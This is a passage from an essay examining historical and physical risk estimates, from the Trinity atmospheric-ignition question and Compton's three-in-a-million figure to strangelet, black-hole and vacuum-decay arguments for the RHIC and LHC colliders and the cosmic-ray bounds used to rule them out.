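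In 1947 David Hawkins, a philosopher and the project's official historian, wrote that energy loss would exceed energy production "by a reasonable factor" at any temperature. He concluded that "science and common sense" had assured the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere. Hawkins wrote after LA-602 and gave essentially the same results, so his account is not independent evidence of what anyone knew in 1945. He also argued that the general stability of matter in the observable universe counted against such a catastrophe. But he admitted that exploding stars might bear on the question, and that almost nobody really knew what made them explode.

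### Recollections of 1942

Bethe and Serber, who both attended the Berkeley meetings, agree that Teller raised the question, Bethe answered it quickly, and Oppenheimer told Compton. According to Serber, Bethe "put in the numbers" and ignition was an open question "only for a few hours". In a recent retelling by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the physicist John Lestone says Bethe came back after an hour and said "rubbish". The laboratory refers readers to *The Los Alamos Primer* for the story, but it appears in the preface Serber added for the 1992 edition, half a century after the event, and not in the wartime text.

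Bethe's accounts vary slightly. In a 1982 interview that Nautilus quotes, he said that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and would not have bothered to make Oppenheimer's trip. In his 1991 interview with Horgan, he described working on the problem before he dismissed it. He may have disbelieved the claim and still checked it. But by 1991 he had spent decades denying the story and said he hoped to "kill it once more", so his recollection of how little it had ever worried him may be unreliable.

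Serber was also annoyed that the story had lasted. He wrote that Oppenheimer made a "big mistake" by mentioning ignition to Compton on the telephone, because Compton "didn't have enough sense to shut up about it". The matter then got into a document that went to Washington, and every so often an official noticed it and sent the question back to the physicists. Serber did not identify or date the document. If he remembered correctly, the government had a written record of the danger, and officials kept treating the question as open after the theorists had dismissed it.

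Compton remembered a visit rather than a telephone call. Sandia's *Early Thermonuclear Weapon Development* (1969) dates the visit to July 1942 and places it at Compton's summer retreat in Michigan, but it says Oppenheimer went for a different reason, to tell Compton that deuterium might make a more powerful bomb. These accounts are compatible, since Oppenheimer could have telephoned first and the two subjects had come up at the same meetings. But because the witnesses disagree about whether Oppenheimer telephoned or travelled by train, their recollections are weak evidence for an exact probability.

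The German record is even thinner. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled in a 1970 memoir that he had asked Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction could be kept under control with absolute certainty, and that Heisenberg had given no final answer. Ord concludes that German scientists, too, considered whether an atomic weapon might cause human extinction, but Speer was the one who asked the question, and his story shows only that Heisenberg failed to reassure him. It also concerns runaway fission in the bomb material, a different fear from Teller's.

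### The night of the test and Teller's letter

Conant recorded his moment of alarm at the flash in his own notes on the test. The notes include the hour his party reached the base camp the evening before and read as if he wrote them within days, which makes them better evidence than any of the later interviews. He described the ignition of the atmosphere as something "once discussed as a possibility and jokingly referred to a few minutes earlier", so people at the base camp knew of the idea. Conant presumably knew the reassurances about it too, but the flash still alarmed him.

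The joke was probably Fermi's. Bethe told Horgan that Fermi did not believe in the danger and offered bets on it to relieve the tension, and that perhaps a few people accepted. According to *Meet the people out to stop humanity from destroying itself*, an article on the website of CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, the scientists could bet on whether the atmosphere would ignite and on whether the fire would spread across New Mexico alone or the whole world. Nobody could have collected winnings if the world had ended, so we can't infer from the bets what odds Fermi or anyone else would have given.

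The most informative document from 1945 is Teller's letter to Fermi of 31 October, which answers likely questions about the hydrogen bomb, including whether it might ignite the air. Teller wrote that in his opinion "the risks were greater" at the first test, but he gave no figure. He had a motive to exaggerate the old doubt, but he was writing to a man who had been at Trinity and knew the physics as well as anyone. He also referred to "our conclusions" at the time of the test. The letter is the best surviving evidence that the theorists had reached a conclusion before July 1945, and that at least one of them thought it less secure than it later became.

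### Bridgman's objection

The question came up again in early 1946, when the United States was preparing the underwater test at Bikini. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize later that year for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe that an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the sea. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, forwarded the letter to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, on 13 March.

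Bridgman, who admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, objected to the form of the argument rather than proposing a mechanism that Bethe had missed. Even the best mind, he wrote, "has not imagination enough to envisage what might happen" far into new territory, and to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". He also worried that if people later learned that physicists had gone ahead on flimsy grounds, they might turn against science in general and suppress its freedom.

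Taken literally, Bridgman's first point would forbid almost any experiment under new conditions, because nobody can list effects that nobody has imagined. But it identifies a weakness that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller conceded five months later, when they allowed that a more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself. Bridgman's letter may have prompted them to write LA-602, though only the dates suggest this. They dated the report 14 August, after the underwater bomb had exploded on 25 July, so it came too late to help with the decision.

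Bethe answered the general worry in public eight months after Trinity. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed his article "Can Air or Water Be Exploded?" on 15 March 1946, two days after Bradbury forwarded Bridgman's letter. AI Impacts writes that the public knew nothing of the risk until many years later, and Nautilus writes that the physicists' fears were little known before 1959. Those claims may be true of the wartime discussions, but the question itself was already in print.

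### Compton's memoir and Buck's article

In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton wrote that igniting the air or the sea would be "the ultimate catastrophe", and that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk it. He also wrote, in a passage CSER quotes, that he had required Oppenheimer's group to reach "a firm and reliable conclusion" that neither air nor water would explode, or else give up the bomb. This condition did not specify a probability. Wiescher and Langanke describe the outcome of the meeting somewhat differently, as an agreement that further experiments would be necessary. If the two men did agree to that, the project did not fully keep to it, because nobody measured nitrogen-nitrogen fusion until after the war.

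The number appeared three years later in "The bomb – the end of the world?", an article about Compton that Pearl Buck wrote for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck was a novelist and Nobel laureate with no scientific training. In a passage reprinted by Inside Science, she wrote that Compton told her he would not proceed if calculation proved the chances of vaporising the Earth to be "more than approximately three in one million". The next sentence is "Calculation proved the figures slightly less -- and the project continued."

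Buck's first sentence gives the highest probability at which Compton would have gone on, and her second gives the result of a calculation. She attributed the limit to Compton, in paraphrase, but named no source for the result.

The result is hard to believe. LA-602 contains no probability of ignition, and neither Bethe nor Serber remembered anyone calculating one. The physicists also could not easily have derived one from the safety factor. To arrive at a figure just below three in a million, they would have had to know their own errors far better than they knew the cross section of nitrogen.

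Compton may well have mentioned the limit, since three in a million is an odd figure for a novelist to invent. AI Impacts argues that he probably set it, because he never disputed Buck's account, although he lived until 1962 and was still lecturing the month before he died. His silence is weak evidence, since few people write to correct a Sunday supplement, and those who do may not be printed. Nautilus also points out that many of Compton's remarks in Buck's article repeat his memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. One of these remarks, that he would prefer Nazi slavery to running the chance, is hard to reconcile with the limit, because if he meant it literally, he would not have accepted a chance of nearly three in a million.

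Bethe thought that Compton, as well as Buck, was poorly informed. He told Horgan that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's better ones, so the danger was "still spooking in his mind" when he gave the interview. If so, Compton could not reliably report what the calculations had proved. But Bethe dated the interview to 1947 or 1948, more than ten years too early. He may also have underrated Compton, who was an expert on X-ray scattering. According to Wiescher and Langanke, LA-602 used Compton's own prediction of the energy loss.

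### Dudley, Bethe and the later life of the number

Dudley, who taught radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, used Buck's figure in a November 1975 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The article, "The Ultimate Catastrophe", described a nuclear explosion that would burn the nitrogen of the air and the hydrogen of the oceans and melt the planet to its core. In his reply the following year, Bethe quoted Dudley's phrase "a probability of slightly less than three parts in a million". By then, Compton's limit was no longer mentioned, and the figure was treated as the physicists' estimate of the risk.

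Bethe wrote that there had never been such a probability and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. He could not have known what Compton said to her, but he had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, so he was close to the ideal witness on whether anyone had calculated a probability. He was not defending the weapons either, since he said in the same letter that he shared Dudley's opposition to nuclear war and saw no need to support it with a false argument.

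Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore laboratory, was less patient. In a classified letter quoted by Inside Science, he declined to clear up Dudley's confusion about "aether energy" and said that a fusion chain reaction in the air or sea was "completely impossible". Dudley accepted some of the criticisms but suggested that ordinary hydrogen might still burn in the ocean. The *Bulletin*'s editor answered this himself, writing that such a reaction needs temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun. He joked that he would rather not invite another letter from Bethe and start a chain reaction in the magazine.

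The number kept changing as people copied it. In a note to his interview with Bethe, Horgan gives Compton's odds as slightly less than "one in three million", which is nine times smaller than Buck's figure. AI Impacts quotes Buck correctly and again presents the figure as a limit, then compares it with the risks that other scientists have been willing to accept from colliders and AI. The figure is also the basis for the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a very powerful AI. All these versions come from two sentences that Buck published fourteen years after the test.

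The participants' own statements suggest that their confidence varied too much for a single figure to represent. Bethe was certain that the atmosphere would not ignite, Fermi was sure enough to joke about it, Teller thought there had been some risk, and Conant had a moment of real doubt. None of them is known to have put a probability on ignition before the test. Three in a million may be the limit Compton had in mind, but there is no good evidence that the physicists ever estimated the danger at that figure.

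## Theoretical arguments that colliders cannot make dangerous objects

Jaffe and colleagues, the physicists who reviewed RHIC, published their reasoning before the collider started. They argued from both theory and cosmic rays, and held that theory alone was enough to exclude a disaster. How far that is true depends on the disaster, because physicists in 1999 did not understand gravity, quark matter and empty space equally well, and they have since learned different things about each.

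### Four conditions for a dangerous strangelet

Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. Under enough pressure, perhaps in the core of a neutron star, they may merge into a single body of quark matter. Two identical quarks cannot occupy the same quantum state, so each additional quark has to take a state of higher energy. If some of them turn into strange quarks, they can drop into low-energy states that no strange quark yet occupies. Strange quarks are heavier, which adds energy, but the drop may release more energy than the extra mass adds. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that this mixture, called strange matter, might have less energy than ordinary nuclei even without pressure. Ordinary nuclei could still survive if he was right, because changing one or two quarks in a nucleus raises its energy. A nucleus could become strange matter only if many of its quarks changed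 almost at once.

A negatively charged strangelet at rest in ordinary material would fall into a nucleus and absorb some of its protons and neutrons, releasing energy. The absorbed protons would make it positive, so it would repel other nuclei. But if strange matter has its lowest energy when negatively charged, the strangelet would capture electrons until it was negative again, then absorb another nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues knew of no absolute barrier to this growth, but they argued that it could not start, because four conditions would all have to hold. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small strangelets would have to live for at least about 10⁻⁷ seconds (long enough to come to rest), the collider would have to be able to make them, and their stable form would have to be negatively charged.

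Whether strange matter is stable in bulk depends largely on the bag constant, the energy needed to turn a given volume of ordinary vacuum into a region where quarks can move freely. It also depends on the forces quarks exert by exchanging gluons, which on average push the quarks apart. Strange matter is stable only if the bag constant is lower than the values physicists usually favoured, so the reviewers called stability unlikely but not impossible.

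Theorists still disagree about whether strange matter could be stable. In *Approaching Stable Quark Matter*, Bai and Chen (2024) used lattice calculations, which simulate quarks and gluons on a grid of points. These calculations cannot yet handle very dense nuclear matter, so they used results for a dense system of pions, which are lighter particles, to limit the bag constant. They concluded that strange matter cannot be stable, provided that quarks in dense matter are completely free and that the paper's approximations hold at energies near the proton's mass. According to *Strange quark matter as dark matter* (2024), however, Witten's hypothesis that strange matter is stable could still be true.

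Bai and Chen did not rule out stable matter made only of up and down quarks, an idea developed in *Quark matter may not be strange* (2017). A stable lump would need the quarks of at least about 300 nucleons, because if smaller lumps were stable, ordinary heavy nuclei would turn into them. *Quantum nucleation of up-down quark matter and astrophysical implications* (2020) gives such lumps a positive charge of 100 or more. Two gold nuclei together contain 394 nucleons, so to make a lump, a collision would have to gather most of them into one cold object. Its positive charge would then repel every nucleus around it.

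Small strangelets are less stable than large ones because forming a surface takes energy, and a small lump has more surface for its volume. Small water droplets evaporate easily for the same reason. Jaffe and colleagues thought strangelets smaller than the equivalent of 10 to 30 nucleons were unlikely to be stable. They estimated that a strangelet able to shed protons or neutrons would usually do so in less than 10⁻⁸ seconds, before it could come to rest. Later work weakened this argument. In *Color-flavor locked strangelets*, Madsen (2001) considered quark matter whose quarks form pairs, much as electrons do in a superconductor, and found that pairing makes strangelets significantly more stable over a wide range of assumptions. Pairing also makes them positively charged.

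### Making a strangelet

A strangelet is a cold object, held together by tens of MeV if at all, while the matter in a heavy-ion collision reaches temperatures of 100 MeV or more. The reviewers repeated a comparison of producing a strangelet this way to making an ice cube in a furnace. To quantify the difficulty, they considered the chance that particles flying out of the collision would stick together. Data from the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS), an older Brookhaven accelerator that fired gold at fixed targets, showed that each added nucleon makes a cluster about 50 times rarer. The reviewers assumed that each added strange quark makes it another five times rarer.

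Their example was a strangelet of 60 quarks, as many as in 20 nucleons, with a charge of −1. It contains 22 strange quarks. Nearly every collision makes a deuterium nucleus, which supplies two nucleons, so the yield per collision is

0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶.

Over RHIC's planned 200 billion collisions, this gives a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The estimate is conservative because it assumes that every suitable cluster rearranges itself into a strangelet, and because it uses a factor of 0.2 for each strange quark, although the AGS data suggested that 0.03 might be more accurate. Using 0.03 lowers the yield per collision from about 10⁻⁴⁶ to about 10⁻⁶⁴, so changing one input by less than a factor of seven changes the result by 18 powers of ten. The exponent is therefore unreliable, but the yield is negligible with either value.

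The calculation covers only one way of making a strangelet. In another, called strangeness distillation, a quark-gluon plasma cools as particles evaporate from its surface. If the plasma contains more ordinary quarks than ordinary antiquarks, strange antiquarks easily pair with the ordinary quarks and escape, while strange quarks accumulate. Jaffe and colleagues gave no probability for this process. They argued that RHIC's plasma would have too small an excess of quarks, and that it would cool by rapid expansion instead of slow evaporation. Results from RHIC supported these arguments, and Ellis and colleagues later wrote that the data had strengthened the case against strangelets at the LHC.

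### The sign of the charge

An up quark has a charge of +2/3, and down and strange quarks each have −1/3, so equal numbers of the three would be neutral. Strange quarks are heavier, so there should be slightly fewer of them, which leaves a positive charge. But gluon forces repel light quarks from one another more than heavy ones, and if these forces are strong enough, strange quarks become the majority and the charge turns negative.

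A few theorists expected negative charges for another reason. According to *Properties of Exotic Matter for Heavy Ion Searches*, published in 1997, a strangelet formed in a collision would shed nucleons and other particles until only a strongly negative remnant survived. In *New solutions for the color-flavor locked strangelets*, Peng, Wen and Chen replied that such remnants have not reached equilibrium, since slower reactions would keep converting their quarks. But they also found slightly negative solutions for strangelets with paired quarks, though positive solutions were more stable for the same parameters. They warned readers not to take the exact values seriously.

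*Intermediate mass strangelets are positively charged* (Madsen 2000) gave a reason that strangelets would stop growing, which the reviewers had lacked. Strange quarks are heavier than up and down quarks and tend to avoid the surface, so a strangelet has too few of them near its edge. This adds a positive charge of about 0.3 × A^(−1/3) per nucleon, where A is the number of quarks divided by three. If bulk strange matter is negative, its charge is at most about a millionth per nucleon for moderately strong gluon forces. The positive surface charge is therefore larger for A from about 100 up to 10¹⁸. Even if a collision made a tiny negative strangelet, and even if strange matter were negative in bulk, the strangelet would become positive as it grew and then stop growing.

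Madsen's calculation includes only the simplest effect of the gluon forces. He admitted that this approximation becomes unreliable when the forces are strong, which is also when the charge might be negative. But his main conclusion depends only on a shortage of strange quarks at the surface. His paper is dated August 2000, two months after RHIC's first collisions.

### Are the four conditions independent?

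Jaffe and colleagues wrote that a catastrophe would require several "independent, robust theoretical arguments" to be wrong simultaneously. If the arguments were independent, the chance that all of them fail would be the product of their separate chances. Some links between the conditions for a catastrophe make the combined chance even smaller. Strong gluon forces make a negative charge more likely, but they also push the quarks apart, which makes strange matter less likely to hold together. A negative charge also makes a strangelet harder to produce because it requires more strange quarks. A 60-quark strangelet needs 22 for a charge of −1, compared with only 12 for a charge of +4. Larger strangelets live longer but are rarer.

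Other connections make a joint failure more likely. Anything that binds quark matter more tightly than expected, such as pairing, makes both large and small lumps more likely to be stable. The reviewers' expectations about stability, lifetime and charge also came largely from the bag model, a simplified theory in which quarks move freely but are confined to a small region. Robert Jaffe, one of the reviewers, had done much of that work himself. If the bag model describes dense matter poorly, all three expectations may be wrong.

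Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of these three arguments has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000. Now suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that the bag model is badly misleading, and that each argument would then have an even chance of being wrong. Each argument's overall chance of being wrong can still be 1 in 10, but the chance that all three are wrong rises to about 1 in 150.

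The production argument rests mainly on measured yields, so it depends less on the assumptions behind the other arguments. Physicists also had the most confidence in it. Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, in a 1999 comment quoted in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), called it conceivable that strangelets exist, unlikely that they are reasonably stable and "exceedingly unlikely" that RHIC could create them. Even if the reviewers were wrong about stability, lifetime and charge, the production figure of 10⁻³⁵ would still apply unless some process such as distillation works much better than expected. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for ways round the reviewers' cosmic-ray bounds but acknowledged that these did not affect the theoretical arguments.

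### Black holes and the weakness of gravity

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, the three CERN theorists who had also found RHIC safe, thought theory was more reliable for black holes than for strangelets, because black holes are simpler (*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, 1999). A mass M becomes a black hole when it is squeezed into a radius R at which 2GM/Rc² reaches 1, where G is Newton's constant of gravity and c is the speed of light. Jaffe and colleagues calculated this ratio as 10⁻²², assuming a mass equivalent to 10⁴ GeV and a radius of 10⁻¹⁵ centimetres, the smallest distance that the flattened nuclei define.

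The reviewers' inputs give about 3 × 10⁻³³, so the published figure makes gravity about 10¹¹ times too strong. The error, apparently an arithmetic slip, remained in the revised paper. It doesn't affect the conclusion, because it exaggerates the danger and both numbers are far below 1. For quantum effects of gravity, the reviewers compared the energy of a pair of colliding nucleons, 200 GeV, with the Planck energy of about 10¹⁹ GeV, at which such effects become strong. They correctly calculated the square of that ratio as about 10⁻³⁴. They wrote that accelerators for which it came anywhere near 1 were "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

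Both calculations assume that Newton's constant applies at distances far smaller than any at which physicists have measured gravity. In 1998 Nima Arkani-Hamed, Savas Dimopoulos and Gia Dvali proposed that it might not. They suggested that gravity is so much weaker than the other forces because it spreads into extra dimensions of space that the other forces cannot enter. If there are n extra dimensions, each curled up with a size L, gravity falls off as 1/r² at distances greater than L, but as 1/r²⁺ⁿ at shorter ones. Gravity between two particles closer together than L would then be stronger than Newton's law predicts, and it could become strong at an energy of about 1 TeV instead of 10¹⁶ TeV. With two extra dimensions, L would have to be a sizeable fraction of a millimetre, and with six, about 10⁻¹² centimetres.

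In 2001 Steven Giddings and Scott Thomas, and independently Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg, worked out that the LHC might make a black hole every second if gravity became strong near 1 TeV. One would form whenever two quarks or gluons passed close enough to each other. The 1998 proposal was already in print when Wilczek gave his reasons for dismissing black holes, though *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* concludes that later advances in string theory undermined them. His conclusion about RHIC still holds, because a pair of nucleons there has only a fifth of a TeV. But within two years, the theoretical argument that Dar and his co-authors had expected to be uncontroversial no longer covered the LHC.

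### Hawking radiation

For the LHC, physicists relied on a different theoretical argument, that any black hole the collider made would be so small that it should vanish at once. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes emit particles as a hot body does, and that they get hotter as they shrink. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would be less than a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero. One made at the LHC would be so hot that it would radiate away its entire mass in about 10⁻²⁶ seconds. Light travels only a few thousandths of the width of a proton in that time, so the black hole would not have time to absorb anything.

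Nobody has observed this radiation from a real black hole. The black holes astronomers know of are far colder than the faint glow left over from the Big Bang, which would drown out their radiation. Jeff Steinhauer and colleagues in Israel have measured an equivalent effect with sound, in an ultracold gas flowing faster than sound travels through it. Their experiments support the mathematics of Hawking's argument but do not test gravity.

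Most physicists accept Hawking radiation because several different derivations give the same temperature, and because without it black holes would violate the laws of thermodynamics. The usual derivation has a gap, because it traces the radiation back to waves far shorter than any at which physicists have tested their theories. Hawking's calculation also assumes that the black hole's mass is well above the energy at which gravity becomes strong, which might not be true of the lightest black holes the LHC could make.

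A more general argument, which does not rely on Hawking's calculation, is that if two quarks can merge into a black hole, quantum theory allows the reverse process. The black hole can therefore also break up into ordinary particles. The claim that such a black hole would be perfectly stable is thus very hard to defend, though the argument does not establish how quickly it must decay. Ellis and colleagues wrote that all known theoretical frameworks exclude stable black holes, but they also considered what would happen if one failed to evaporate.

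### Vacuum decay

Water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it, and then it suddenly turns to ice. The liquid is metastable: another state has less energy, but a barrier stands in the way. Empty space might be metastable too. If a small bubble of lower-energy vacuum formed, its interior would release energy in proportion to its volume, while its wall would cost energy in proportion to its area. For a bubble of radius r, the total is

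4πr²σ − (4/3)πr³ε,

where σ is the energy of the wall per unit area and ε is the energy released per unit volume. A bubble smaller than 2σ/ε collapses, and a larger one grows without limit. To cause vacuum decay, a collision would therefore have to make a bubble above this critical size.

Jaffe and colleagues did not know σ or ε, or whether a lower-energy vacuum existed. Physicists had established that the vacuum is stable as far as the strong nuclear force is concerned. They knew much less about the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, since nobody had yet found its particle. Jaffe and colleagues thought that a transition would need far more concentrated energy than RHIC could supply, but they admitted that it was difficult to give a "compelling, unequivocal bound" from theory alone, so they relied on evidence from cosmic rays for this disaster.

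The LHC experiments announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012. Its mass, about 125 GeV, was the last missing number in the Standard Model, the established theory of particles and forces. With it, theorists could calculate the energy of empty space for Higgs fields much stronger than the present one. Given the measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark, that energy drops below its present value once the field exceeds roughly 10¹⁰ or 10¹¹ GeV. The calculation implies that the vacuum is metastable, with an expected lifetime of more than 10⁵⁰ years, compared with the universe's present age of about 10¹⁰ years. However, a top quark about 1 per cent lighter would make the vacuum stable, and unknown particles might too.

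Metastability was speculation in 2000, but the best-tested theory now predicts it, if that theory holds at such energies. The same calculation gives the height of the barrier, and the LHC's collisions fall short of the required energy scale by a factor of about a million. Even with enough energy, two colliding particles would have to turn into many Higgs particles moving in step, which theorists expect to be extremely rare.

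The LHC has tested a milder case of this kind, the sphaleron, which is a lump of fields that should need only about 9 TeV to form. The CMS Collaboration (2026), in *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons*, found that at most 0.34 per cent of sufficiently energetic quark collisions produce one. This limit is consistent with theory but tests it only weakly, since most theorists expect a far smaller fraction.

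In 2015 Philipp Burda, Ruth Gregory and Ian Moss calculated that a very small black hole could start vacuum decay despite the barrier, much as a speck of dust starts ice forming in supercooled water, and they discussed black holes made in colliders. Evaporation, which is expected to keep such black holes from harming the Earth, would not prevent this, because a black hole would be most effective at starting decay when it was small and about to disappear. In 2022 Alessandro Strumia disputed the result, arguing that black holes do not cause rapid decay. The danger would in any case require a metastable vacuum and extra dimensions large enough for the LHC to make black holes, and cosmic rays would have made such black holes too.

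### What the colliders found

Physicists looked for strangelets at the AGS before RHIC started. Armstrong, Barish and colleagues, in *Search for Strange Quark Matter Produced in Relativistic Heavy Ion Collisions*, sampled about 30 billion of the most head-on collisions and found no strangelets. Their detector would have caught only a small share of any produced, so they could conclude only that fewer than about one such collision in 100 million makes one. Van Buren, in *Negatively Charged Strangelet Search using the E864 Spectrometer at the AGS*, reported similar limits from the same experiment for negatively charged strangelets, which are the dangerous kind. These limits apply only to strangelets that live longer than 50 billionths of a second.

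*Strangelet Search at the BNL Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider*, by Abelev, Aggarwal and colleagues, describes a search using detectors 18 metres from the collision point, almost in line with the beam. Magnets bend ordinary charged fragments away from these detectors, but a strangelet has so little charge for its mass that it would fly nearly straight. It would also deposit its energy in a narrower spot than a spray of neutrons does. The search found no candidate among 61 million head-on collisions recorded in 2004, which puts the upper limit on production between a few strangelets per million and a few per ten million such collisions.

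These searches cannot replace the theoretical argument. The RHIC limit applies to the most head-on 4 per cent of collisions, or 8 billion of the planned 200 billion. Even at a rate of one strangelet per 10 million of these collisions, the machine could have made 800 strangelets without contradicting the search. The estimate of 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision is almost 40 powers of ten below any rate the detectors could test.

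The search for black holes has covered much more of the possible range. An evaporating black hole would spray many energetic particles in all directions. The CMS Collaboration, which runs one of the LHC's two largest detectors, looked for such events in data from 2016 to 2018, covering some 10¹⁶ proton collisions at 13 TeV. It excluded black holes lighter than 8.4 to 11.4 TeV, depending on the model, at 95 per cent confidence. That leaves only a narrow range of masses below the collider's maximum energy, and few collisions could reach it because a single pair of quarks or gluons rarely carries most of its protons' energy. But a black hole that did not evaporate, which is the case that worried the LHC's critics, would leave no such spray, so the search provides less evidence about it.

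Dunlop and Fischer (2026) report in *The many lives of RHIC* that RHIC delivered its last colliding beams in February 2026 and that Brookhaven is dismantling one of its two rings to make way for an electron-ion collider. CERN switched off the LHC on 29 June 2026 for an upgrade and plans to start the new version in 2030. The upgrade will raise the collision rate to as much as ten times the original design but will hardly change the collision energy, so the new version will be much better at revealing rare products than at making heavier black holes.

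## Natural experiments: what cosmic rays show

Detectors can look for dangerous products only once a collider is running, but cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years before RHIC, and physicists could count those in advance. The RHIC reviewers used this count to argue against the risks of both strangelets and vacuum decay, and relied on it almost entirely for vacuum decay.

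The cosmic-ray argument has four premises:

1. Cosmic rays cause collisions that resemble the collider's in every respect that bears on the disaster.
2. At least N such collisions have happened in places we know something about.
3. If any of them had caused the disaster, we would see the effects.
4. We see no such effects.

If all four hold, the chance that a single collision causes the disaster is probably not much more than 1/N. The probability p that a collider causes the disaster in n collisions is then at most about n/N.

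This bound is slightly too low. If the probability of disaster per collision were exactly 1/N, N collisions would cause one disaster on average, but there would still be a 37 per cent chance of none. A note added in 2015 to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that the RHIC bounds have this weakness. The bound at 95 per cent confidence is 3/N, which makes little difference when N is enormous.

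The first premise is harder to justify. Kent stresses that data alone cannot establish a bound, because physicists must use theory to decide which natural collisions are similar enough to count. The bound can therefore be no more certain than that decision.

### Vacuum decay and the past light cone

The argument is simplest for vacuum decay, because the damage would spread at almost the speed of light. A decay would already have destroyed us if it had begun anywhere in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. In *How stable is our vacuum?*, Hut and Rees (1983) estimated how many violent collisions have happened in this region.

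They considered cosmic rays above 10²⁰ eV. Mack and McNees (2018), in *Bounds on extra dimensions from micro black holes*, reconstruct the calculation. There are about 10⁻²³ such particles per cubic metre, so at any moment a cube of space 46,000 kilometres across contains one. For the cross section Hut and Rees took 10⁻⁵² square metres, roughly the square of the quantum wavelength that corresponds to this energy. Multiplying the density by itself, by the cross section and by the speed of light gives

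10⁻²³ × 10⁻²³ × 10⁻⁵² × (3 × 10⁸) = 3 × 10⁻⁹⁰ collisions per cubic metre per second.

The size of the past light cone is roughly the cube of the speed of light times the fourth power of the universe's age. For an age of 10 billion years, that is 2.7 × 10⁹⁵ cubic metres times seconds. Multiplying this by the collision rate per cubic metre per second gives about 800,000 collisions, each with some seven million times the energy of a proton collision at the LHC. Hut and Rees gave their result as 10⁵.

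Mack and McNees repeated the estimate with newer data from the Pierre Auger Observatory, which show a steep fall in the number of cosmic rays above about 3 × 10¹⁹ eV, and got only a few thousand collisions. The number probably falls because such particles lose energy as they cross cosmological distances. They may therefore be common near their sources and rare elsewhere, and Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, argues that collisions at the sources probably exceed the usual estimate by tens of orders of magnitude.

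RHIC raised a further question, because it would collide whole nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues credit the 1983 paper with the answer, but Hut, in *Vacuum Stability*, recalls that the paper did not directly address heavy ions and that he extended the analysis to them in a conference talk published in 1984. The reviewers updated his figures and found that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had taken place in our past light cone. Against the 2 × 10¹¹ collisions planned for RHIC, this gives

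p < (2 × 10¹¹) / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

The "comparable" collisions were between iron nuclei, but RHIC would use gold. Very heavy nuclei are about 100,000 times rarer than iron among cosmic rays, so collisions between two of them are 10¹⁰ times rarer. The reviewers therefore gave a bound of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ for gold. Their formula also contains a factor for the mass of the nucleus, which they seem to have left out of the calculation. Including it weakens the bound about thirtyfold, to 6 × 10⁻²⁵. They had no direct measurements of very heavy nuclei at the relevant energies and had to extrapolate from lower energies, but the bound would still be tiny even if the estimate were wrong by many powers of ten.

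The cosmic-ray evidence covers only collisions between two particles or two nuclei. According to *Destroying the universe*, an essay on whether an advanced civilisation could deliberately trigger vacuum decay, cosmic rays can't show that it would be safe to bring a great many particles together at one point, because no such collision has ever happened naturally. This limitation doesn't affect RHIC or the LHC, which collide particles or nuclei in pairs.

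### The Moon

A strangelet, unlike a decaying vacuum, would do harm only where it came to rest in ordinary matter. The reviewers therefore needed a target that cosmic rays had struck for a long time and that clearly had not become strange matter. The Earth is a poor choice because its atmosphere stops cosmic rays and consists of light nuclei, which are unlikely to make strangelets. The Moon is a better choice because it has no atmosphere and its soil contains iron.

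Iron nuclei with at least 10 GeV per nucleon strike the Moon about 5 × 10¹² times a second. The lowest measurement from six Apollo landing sites puts iron at about 1.2 per cent of the nuclei in lunar soil, so about 6 × 10¹⁰ of these impacts each second are iron on iron. At that rate, the Moon undergoes as many of these collisions in a little over three seconds as the total number planned for RHIC over ten years. Over 5 billion years, the Moon's total is about 10²⁸.

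If each of those collisions were as good a test as one at RHIC, p would be below 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. But 10 GeV per nucleon matches only the energy of the older AGS. Impacts at 20 TeV per nucleon, equivalent to RHIC's energy, are about 400,000 times rarer.

There is also the problem of speed. A strangelet made at RHIC might be almost at rest in the laboratory. When a cosmic ray of equivalent energy hits a nucleus on the Moon, anything that forms at rest relative to the collision as a whole flies into the ground at 99.995 per cent of the speed of light. A strangelet, like a nucleus, is held together by only a few MeV per nucleon, and further collisions would probably smash it before it stopped. For a strangelet with the mass of 20 nucleons and a charge of −1, the reviewers calculated

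chance of surviving = exp[−350(γ − 1)], where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

The chance is about 17 per cent at a tenth of the speed of light, 3 × 10⁻²⁴ at half the speed of light, and roughly 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ for the strangelet in the example, which has a γ of about 100.

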